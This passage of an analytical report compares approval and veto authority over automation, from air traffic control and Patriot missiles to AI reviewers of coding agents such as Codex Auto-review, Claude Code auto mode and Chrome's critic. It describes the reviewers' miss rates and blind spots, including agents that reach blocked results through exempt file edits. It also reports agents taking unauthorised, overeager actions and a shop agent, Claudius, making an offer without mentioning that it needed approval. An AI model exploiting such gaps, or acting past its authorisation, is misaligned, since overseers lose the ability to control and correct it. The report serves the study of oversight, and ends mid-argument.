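Under a 1990s American proposal called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods tested the idea by asking four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot to deal with an incident together, using a static picture of a future radar screen and mocked-up pages from future rule books.

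In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, and then its altitude reports stopped too, so nobody knew how high it was. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while another expected it to circle near its destination until its planned arrival time.

The group came up with four ways to step in, each weaker than the one before, and found something wrong with all of them.

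| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | A "mad scramble" for the controller, and perhaps twice the spacing needed |
| Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre before making it | Too many messages in the middle of an emergency |
| Take control of only the aircraft in front | The ones behind could do anything, and the mixture might push aircraft together |
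| Warn pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody knew what it would do, so the warning would tell them little |

"Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" one controller asked. Another pointed out that the pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their collision-avoidance displays. By the end, the controllers had convinced themselves that they had no role in the incident.

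### The double bind

Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft are in danger, so he has to restrict many of them. That slows traffic, adds to his workload and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If he waits, he learns which aircraft matter, but by then he has time to instruct only a few and must make most of their decisions for them while the situation gets worse.

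Controllers may not learn from experience when to step in. After a narrow escape, they tend to step in earlier. But when an early intervention works, they can't tell whether it was needed, so they may gradually start waiting longer again, until the next scare. Similarly, a user who stops a coding agent early doesn't find out what it would have done.

Six people discussing a still picture can't show how often real controllers would fail. They were also new to the rules, and Dekker and Woods accept that practice might help a little. But the group had no time limit and still couldn't agree on anything, and the same conflict appeared when the researchers tried turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. Training wouldn't remove that conflict, because controllers would still lack the evidence to intervene early and would run short of time if they waited.

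An alarm could prompt the controller to step in, but setting its threshold involves a trade-off. A computer can predict an anomaly, such as two aircraft passing too close, but it has much more trouble recognising an exception, where the pilots aren't coping with the anomaly. An alarm that sounds early will often flag conflicts that the pilots were about to solve. If it sounds only once they have plainly failed, the controller has to take over when the conflict is already well under way.

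Dekker and Woods would rather have the automation report continuously on how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the supervisor can ask why and get involved gradually. For instance, a coding agent could report that it had failed a safety check twice and was running out of permitted ways to continue. The user would then know this before the agent tried to switch the check off.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

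Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, distinguishes three positions a person can be in. Someone driving in heavy traffic is in the loop, and someone asleep while a coffee machine runs on a timer is out of it. A supervisor is "on the loop" and only has to make sure the automation works and step in if it doesn't. Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, considers this position the tricky one. Anyone who had to supervise the coffee machine all night would get very little sleep, even though the coffee would nearly always be fine.

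People are bad at this kind of watching, and they get worse quickly. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer took a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate changed little. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. The signals came every two or three minutes on average, far more often than most supervisors of automation have to act.

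A supervisor may also lose situation awareness, the ability to know what is happening, understand it, and predict what comes next. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system that then failed. Those who had left more of the deciding to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. The loss of awareness was smaller when people had kept some control, and Endsley and Kiris attributed most of it to the change from working on the problem to watching the system work on it.

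This loss matters most when the automation gives no sign of trouble. Barshi cites Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. The pilots had probably not noticed that the autopilot had never switched from holding a compass heading to following the programmed route. They could have corrected the course at any time, but they had no reason to think it was wrong. Barshi wants automation to show its current state and what it is about to do, and wants supervisors to maintain "proper paranoia".

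### Trusting an alarm and trusting its silence

Supervisors who can't watch everything usually depend on alarms. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguished two kinds of trust in them, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (taking no precautions when it is quiet). The students in Skitka's experiment showed too much of both. They followed their aid's wrong instructions and missed events that it failed to report.

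In principle, false alarms should only make people slower to comply with alarms, and missed events should only make them less willing to rely on silence. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students who did a tracking task while an imperfect aid watched a set of gauges. Missed events mainly affected reliance, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and did more damage to overall performance.

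Reliance matters especially for veto holders, because an action runs if the alarm stays quiet and they do nothing. Suppose an alarm monitors the 10,000 actions from the earlier example, 50 of which are harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It sounds about 145 times, and 45 of those warnings (31%) are correct. It stays quiet for the other 9,855 actions, only five of which are harmful. The supervisor correctly learns that most warnings are false and that unflagged actions are almost always harmless, which encourages them to dismiss warnings and to stop checking actions when the alarm is quiet.

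### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work under either kind of authority. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting off the first salvo of a nuclear war. Safeguard gave operators few chances to influence what the computer did.

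During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first loss. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification signal and received no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

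The inquiry found that the computer's definition of such a missile was far too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air traffic around them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but the crew thought waiting would put their own lives at risk.

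According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile themselves, so the loss of the Tornado isn't a clear example of veto authority failing. They could have refused, but everything they could see supported firing.

The second loss came after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. They left the computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. In effect, this added an approval step to a system that otherwise allowed only a veto. But making a launcher ready was also a routine way to prepare for action, so an officer could give approval without meaning to.

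That happened on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries prepared, and either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and found a US Navy F/A-18.

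A press report in the AI Incident Database gives a somewhat different version, based on a summary from US Central Command. In that version, the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted a coordination centre, which made the same mistake. In both accounts, the people doing the second check saw a missile track, not an aircraft.

An Army board wanted the battalion officer reprimanded for failing to abort the missile after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and to use the remaining veto, someone had to realise during the missile's flight that the system they had learned to trust was wrong.

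A general at the Army's air defence school later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people can't sustain that kind of vigilance, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal authority the crew has. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had reduced its Patriot crews' training and experience.

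The false alarms were rare relative to how often Patriot observed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With 60 Patriot units deployed, the system may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could produce a tragedy. But because real missiles were so scarce, the two engagements that hit friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements.

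A default of holding fire would have made sense only if hitting a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through, according to the break-even rule with p at 2 in 11. It is not obvious that it was, since the missile might have carried a chemical warhead. Patriot also engaged all nine real missiles, eight or nine of them successfully. The automatic mode was a reasonable choice against ballistic missiles, but it applied to anything the computer labelled as one, correctly or not.

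After the second loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot crews to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's output, but Hawley reports that tests of upgraded software still produced similar incidents when events did not go as expected.

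### Consent and exception compared

Few experiments have compared approval and veto authority on the same task. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones looking for targets. The drones' automation either waited for the operator's consent or acted unless the operator objected, and in a third condition the operator did everything by hand. For half the participants the automation was always right, and for the other half it was right 95% of the time.

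Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that this design set one level of automation for the whole job, so nobody could tell which part had benefited. In their experiment, the drones always flew themselves, and only the help with weapons and scheduling varied. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four drones that had to hit targets on a tight timetable. They worked through a quiet session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

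Three participants had a text table of the schedule, three had a colour-coded timeline, and three had the timeline plus advice from the computer on how to avoid busy periods. These nine had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. For the other three, the computer armed and fired the weapons automatically after giving them up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Performance, Ruff and colleagues (2002)** | Consent did better than exception or manual control |
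| **Performance, their 2004 follow-up** | No difference |
| **Score in quiet sessions, Cummings and Mitchell** | No difference |
| **Score in busy sessions, Cummings and Mitchell** | Exception matched manual firing with the table or timeline, and beat manual firing with the computer's advice |
| **Understanding of current events, Cummings and Mitchell** | Highest under exception, though the differences could be due to chance |
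| **Predicting what would happen next, Cummings and Mitchell** | No difference |

People who didn't have to arm and fire had more time to look at the screen, which may explain why they understood the current situation better. But they also let the computer hit more cancelled targets than people with the timeline did. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to automation bias. The evidence is weak, because the 12 participants hit only eight wrong targets in total and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Participants with the text table also hit more wrong targets than those with the timeline, even though they fired every weapon themselves, so complacency can't be the whole explanation.

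Cummings and Mitchell treat the group with the computer's advice as roughly equivalent to management by consent, and note that this group did worst. The comparison is misleading because the computer was suggesting changes to the timetable, not asking participants to approve its shots. The participants wore themselves out requesting delays to targets, so their low scores are better evidence about distracting advice than about consent.

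One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six, and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Ignoring some of the drones therefore worked better, at least for these two people. It is also much safer under approval than under veto, because a neglected drone that needs approval can't fire at a target that commanders have cancelled.

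Consent has a modest advantage in one small study and no clear advantage in the others. None of these experiments had enough participants to establish how often people would make rare but serious mistakes, which matters most in choosing between consent and veto.

### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Users of coding agents often move on their own from approving each action to stepping in only when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

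Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still supervising, but with a different strategy. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, noting that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

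The rise in interruptions could come entirely from more sessions running without manual approval. Suppose users interrupt only in those sessions, and that the sessions' share of turns matches their share of all sessions. New users would then interrupt in 25% of those turns (5 ÷ 20), and experienced users in about 22% (9 ÷ 40). The overall rate would nearly double without anyone watching more closely. Real users surely interrupt in other sessions too, so these figures are only illustrative, but the two trends together don't establish that people become better supervisors.

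The reasons for interrupting also don't suggest that users are mainly catching dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm. However, Claude itself sorted the reasons, and the published list covers only the common ones.

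Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input, and new users started with manual approval because it was the default. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as good news. Both interpretations may be right, but they depend on other information about the work. Judging how well users supervise would require knowing how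 many harmful actions they had a chance to stop and how many they did stop.

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The Patriot officer was in that position and still didn't intervene. Programmers have some advantages over him. They can usually test an agent's work before releasing it, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. Anthropic cautions that users may be slower to stop approving each action in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

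Interrupting works best when an agent goes wrong gradually, for example by rewriting the wrong part of a program. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and the longest run for more than 45 minutes, which gives an attentive user time to notice a mistaken approach. But a command that deletes shared branches can finish in a second or two, which may be too soon for the user to read it and interrupt.

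## AI reviewers now in use

A reviewing model can approve or reject a command before it starts, whereas a user may be too late to interrupt one that deletes shared branches. By late 2026, such reviewers were checking coding agents' commands in Codex and Claude Code, and an agent's clicks and typing in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic had also tested an AI manager that had to approve an AI shopkeeper's financial decisions. All four reviewers have approval authority, at least on paper, although Google describes its reviewer as having a veto. They differ more in which actions they review and who can overrule them.

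### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. To do anything else, the agent has to request an exception. With Auto-review turned on, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user, but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

In the 10,000-action snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer received 720 requests, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

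The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved in March 2026. The 0.9% it refused were all false alarms only if the staff were right every time. Some users approve commands they don't understand, so a few of those refusals may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many of the seven denials in the snapshot were justified.

OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so OpenAI made some up. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the invented overeager actions, in which an agent sends data where it shouldn't, weakens security or does something irreversible without the user having asked. It scored 96.1% on another test, but that test counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than catching a particular action. The reviewer in these tests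 was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly. Stronger models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted.

If Codex's Auto-review times out, the requested action doesn't run, because the sandbox still forbids it. Auto-review therefore has approval authority, but only over requests to leave the sandbox. An agent can damage files in the folder it is allowed to edit without requesting approval. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, left Codex out of a comparison of reviewers because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached Auto-review under the default sandbox.

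Fixed rules settle some of the remaining cases. OpenAI (2026) reports that, internally, it lets Codex run a few harmless commands outside the sandbox without review, such as listing proposed code changes. It also blocks some websites outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow them instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. That is sensible, since a reviewer with written instructions to approve most requests would do so without scrutiny.

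When the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent can look for a safer method or ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, it found an acceptable solution more than half the time. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

In Auto-review, a user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes this approval into account when it reviews the retry, but may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A user who controls the settings can still switch to a mode without a reviewer.

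These figures date from April 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, as Anthropic noted when comparing the two companies' products. OpenAI also uses Auto-review as one of the controls on its own persistent agents, as described in *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*.

### Anthropic's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect them afterwards in the project's version history. Auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox, although users can combine the two.

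Users can write rules that let commands skip review. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule allowing anything that starts with "python", because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, but a rule that allows one script may still let through a harmful option that the user never thought of. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

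The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. Actions that pass the filter run, and for the rest the model considers the same material again, reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
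|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both its filter and its reasoning stage flag it. The reasoning stage can release actions the filter flagged but can't block any that the filter passed, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter flags about 850, and the reasoning stage releases about 810 of those. It also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter flagged.

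The reasoning stage evidently does more than cut false alarms, which Anthropic could also have done by making the filter less strict. d′, the measure of how well a detector separates harmful actions from harmless ones, is about 2.9 for the filter alone and 3.6 for both stages together. If the filter were adjusted to stop only 0.4% of harmless actions, it would catch about 59% of the overeager ones, while the two stages catch 83%. This estimate is rough because it assumes bell curves and the two rates come from different sets of actions.

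If one action in 200 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the reasoning stage is worth its extra misses only if missing a harmful action is less than about 155 times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to only a single retry, because the agent is told why it was blocked and looks for another way. This seems to favour the stricter filter, but auto mode also stops and turns to the user after 20 blocks in a session. Harmless work alone would reach that limit after about 235 actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

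The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. They exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

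#### What the classifier receives

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier because they might sway it, and the results of the agent's tool calls because they may contain text written by outsiders. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

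Withholding results from the classifier can deprive it of facts it needs to judge a command. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since filled a few of these gaps by using ordinary software to gather the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

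OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. That gives it more evidence about the job number and also more of the agent's own account of events. Anthropic's test supports withholding this information, but it used Anthropic's own classifier and cases, so it doesn't establish which choice is better for Codex.

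#### Work handed to other agents

A Claude Code agent can delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. If a user asked the main agent to clean up old branches, and the main agent told a subagent to delete every remote branch older than 90 days, a classifier that checked only the subagent's session would classify the deletion as clearly authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the user's own messages are still available, and can block the task.

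The classifier has approval authority over the start of a subagent's task. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its work, but it can't block the result. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning if the classifier objects or a note to verify the work if the classifier is unavailable. The warning may still be useful, because the subagent's actions have each passed review separately and may look worse together.

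#### No answer, and too many refusals

If the classifier returns no answer, or one that Claude Code can't read, the action doesn't run. The user sees a message that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". The classifier has approval authority because its silence blocks the action. In some setups, ten responses in a row without a verdict can also end the agent's turn.

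If a command in a terminal session would delete something critical, such as the user's whole home folder, Claude Code asks the user directly and starts a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't respond in time, it refuses the command. Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list also sets a deadline, but there the computer acts when the time is up. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops asking and refuses such commands immediately until the user sends a new message.

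After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to approve or refuse the pending action. Approving it turns auto mode back on. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs at that limit because there was nobody to ask. By late November, it had changed the rule so that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. A few false alarms are now less likely to end a long unattended run, but an agent that keeps proposing bad actions no longer has to stop.

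Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. This is plausible because, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent errors in a row would almost never happen, so a run of refusals must usually have a common cause. That could be a company server the classifier doesn't recognize, or an agent that keeps trying to get the same forbidden result.

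#### Overruling the classifier

Users can clear most blocks by asking for the action specifically. For example, an instruction to force-push a named branch authorises overwriting a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The authorisation normally covers only that one action. Neither a user's request nor an exception can clear a "hard deny", such as the block on sending confidential data to an outside destination. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

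Companies can add their own rules for the classifier, but a developer's personal exception can override the company's ordinary ones. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate list of fixed prohibitions, which software applies before the classifier receives anything. A user can also forbid something in conversation, such as pushing code to the server. Unlike a fixed prohibition, that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, because the classifier rereads it from the transcript each time.

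Auto mode has changed since Anthropic published its error rates. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, the list of blocked actions is longer, and auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic reported better results in August, among them that the model blocked 89% of planted commands in the study with paid testers. On a set of synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Neither test used the 52 overeager actions, so it isn't known how much the 17% miss rate on those actions has changed.

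### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work running software and servers. Each request made the user's goal clear but was vague about the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised.

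Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Their published rates fit only one set of whole numbers:

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked the action** | 27 | 22 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 64 | 47 |
| **Action was exempt from review** | 51 | 42 |

Exempt edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, but the exemption adds only about 11 percentage points to the miss rate. If the classifier had reviewed these edits and caught the same share as it did elsewhere, it would have stopped about 15 of them, and the miss rate would have been about 70% instead of 81%.

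The classifier's decisions caused most of the problem. On this test, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random (its d′ was about zero). Making it stricter or more lenient would only have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose requests for AmPermBench that leave unclear what the user agreed to. In ordinary work, the user's words often make this clear. The result does fit Anthropic's own diagnosis that the classifier tends to recognise a dangerous action but misjudge whether the user agreed to it.

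The exemption did the most damage in jobs clearing out old files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents edited the underlying records directly and got the same result without review. A real workplace would probably have the tool installed, so its agents might do this less often. But all edits inside a project are exempt on the assumption that they do less harm than commands, and these edits did the same harm.

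Wu, Chen and colleagues ran another independent test in October 2026. They kept auto mode's rules and two-stage design but used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so their results are weak evidence about Claude. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. The runs without approval used different surrounding software, which may explain some of the gap.

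The AI reviewer Caper runs each command in an isolated workspace and lists what the command did, and a model then decides whether to keep the result or undo it. When Caper's developers substituted it for the classifier and changed nothing else, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

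An example from Wu, Chen and colleagues shows the reason. The command "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. A classifier that receives only the command can't tell which it will delete, however carefully it reasons. Caper has approval authority even though the command has already run, because its effects don't become permanent until the model approves them. The method doesn't work for emails or payments, which nobody can undo once they have left the computer.

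### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome, one model plans an agent's work on web pages and another, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before it reaches the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of a user shopping for a T-shirt. The planning model reads the shop's pages and proposes adding a shirt to the cart. The critic decides whether that action serves the user's goal.

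The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the page's raw content, so that text on a malicious site can't influence it directly. This goes further than Anthropic's precautions but also limits what the critic can judge. From a description of the click, it could probably tell that buying a television has nothing to do with the user's request, but it might not be able to tell that the shirt is the wrong size if only the page gives the size.

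Parker writes that the critic will "veto" a misaligned action, and a few lines later that its job is to "just approve or reject an action." Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, also mixes approval and veto, calling the critic a gatekeeper that "vetoes the action instantly". The test of silence depends on what Chrome does when the critic crashes or takes too long, which neither account describes. In Parker's flow chart, the action runs after the critic approves it, so the critic more likely has approval authority. But an engineer could build the same flow chart with either default, as the settings in Kubernetes show.

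Google's critic checks every action the planning model proposes. When it rejects one, it gives feedback to the planning model, which can try a different plan. If the plans keep failing, the planning model can return control to the user, but Google doesn't specify after how many rejections.

Users have both approval and veto authority over the agent. They can follow its steps in a log and stop it at any time, which gives them a veto over ordinary clicks. Chrome is designed to pause before purchases, payments and messages until the user gives permission or completes the step. It also asks before visiting banking and medical sites on a fixed list and before signing in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before sensitive actions, so it may take some without asking. Google does not give miss or false-alarm rates for the critic in either account.

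### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent named Claudius. The shop had lost money, partly because Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which stated in one message, "All financial decisions require CEO approval."

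The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Even so, discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

The fall in discounts doesn't mean that Claudius became less generous overall, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $5 and ten refunds of $25, which cost $750 in total. Giving 20 discounts and 30 refunds instead would cost $850. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts, but concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

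It is also unclear whether the manager caused the changes. During the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models, better instructions, and tools for tracking costs and customers. The staff gradually tired of pressing it for deals. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

The manager's authority may also have been weaker than the rule suggests. Anthropic doesn't describe any software that blocked a discount until the manager approved it, so Claudius may have had to apply the rule to itself. Claudius once offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and didn't mention that the job would need the manager's approval until another employee objected. If the manager had stopped responding, Claudius might still have been able to grant discounts.

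Human approval of purchases had a firmer basis because Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it couldn't buy stock without a person, regardless of its instructions. The manager had a broader job than the reviewers in Codex or Chrome, since it set sales targets and discussed strategy as well as ruling on requests. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, which Anthropic suspects gave them the same blind spots.

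### Why the figures can't rank approval and veto

The four systems look more alike in their default on silence than in anything else.

| | Auto-review | Auto mode | Chrome critic | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the reviewer is silent** | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run | Probably doesn't run; Google's accounts don't cover this | Shopkeeper is supposed to wait |
| **Coverage** | Requests to leave the sandbox, 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot | Mainly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Every proposed action | Financial decisions |
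| **Timing** | Before the action | Before the action, plus a warning-only check of subagents' finished work | Before the action | Before the action |
| **Finality** | User can approve one retry, which the reviewer may refuse | User can clear most blocks by naming the action, but not hard denies | Planning model can try again or return control to the user | Staff could step in |

None of the four reviewers clearly has only a veto, so their results can't show whether approval authority works better than veto authority. Even if one did, the comparison would be limited because the published rates mostly measure how well a reviewer judges the actions it examines. The choice between approval and veto matters when the reviewer doesn't examine an action in time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often that happens.

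The error rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers aren't comparable. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but OpenAI tested on invented cases and Anthropic on 52 real ones. Their false-alarm rates, 0.9% for OpenAI and 0.4% for Anthropic, may also have different denominators. OpenAI counted only requests that reached its reviewer. As a share of all 10,000 actions in its snapshot, its seven denials come to 0.07%. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls but doesn't specify whether they included calls exempt from review.

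The choice of test set can greatly change a reviewer's measured catch rate. Auto mode's classifier caught 83% of Anthropic's real overeager actions, 89% of the commands planted in its study and about 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed in AmPermBench. The versions differed, but the spread is far wider than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures.

Approval rates are also a poor guide to how strict a reviewer is. Auto-review approved 99% of requests and the shop's manager about 89%, but the manager was almost certainly more lenient. Most requests to leave a sandbox are harmless, while most of Claudius's requests would have cost the shop money. Reviewers also use different thresholds. Measured alone, Anthropic's fast filter would show a far lower miss rate and a far higher false-alarm rate than the finished product, although both use the same model.

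A fair test would keep the agent, reviewing model, instructions, tasks and exemptions the same and change only the default when the reviewer doesn't respond. The reviewer would also need to be late or unavailable some of the time, because otherwise the two defaults might give nearly identical results. Auto-review and auto mode both have approval authority, but even comparing them on equal terms would require changing Codex's sandbox policy, as Wu, Chen and colleagues point out.

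## Whether AI overseers share the failings of human ones

Without such a test, the main guide to how a reviewing model would behave with each kind of authority is the research on people. Applying that research to models relies on an argument from analogy:

1. People with approval or veto authority over automation often let harmful actions through.
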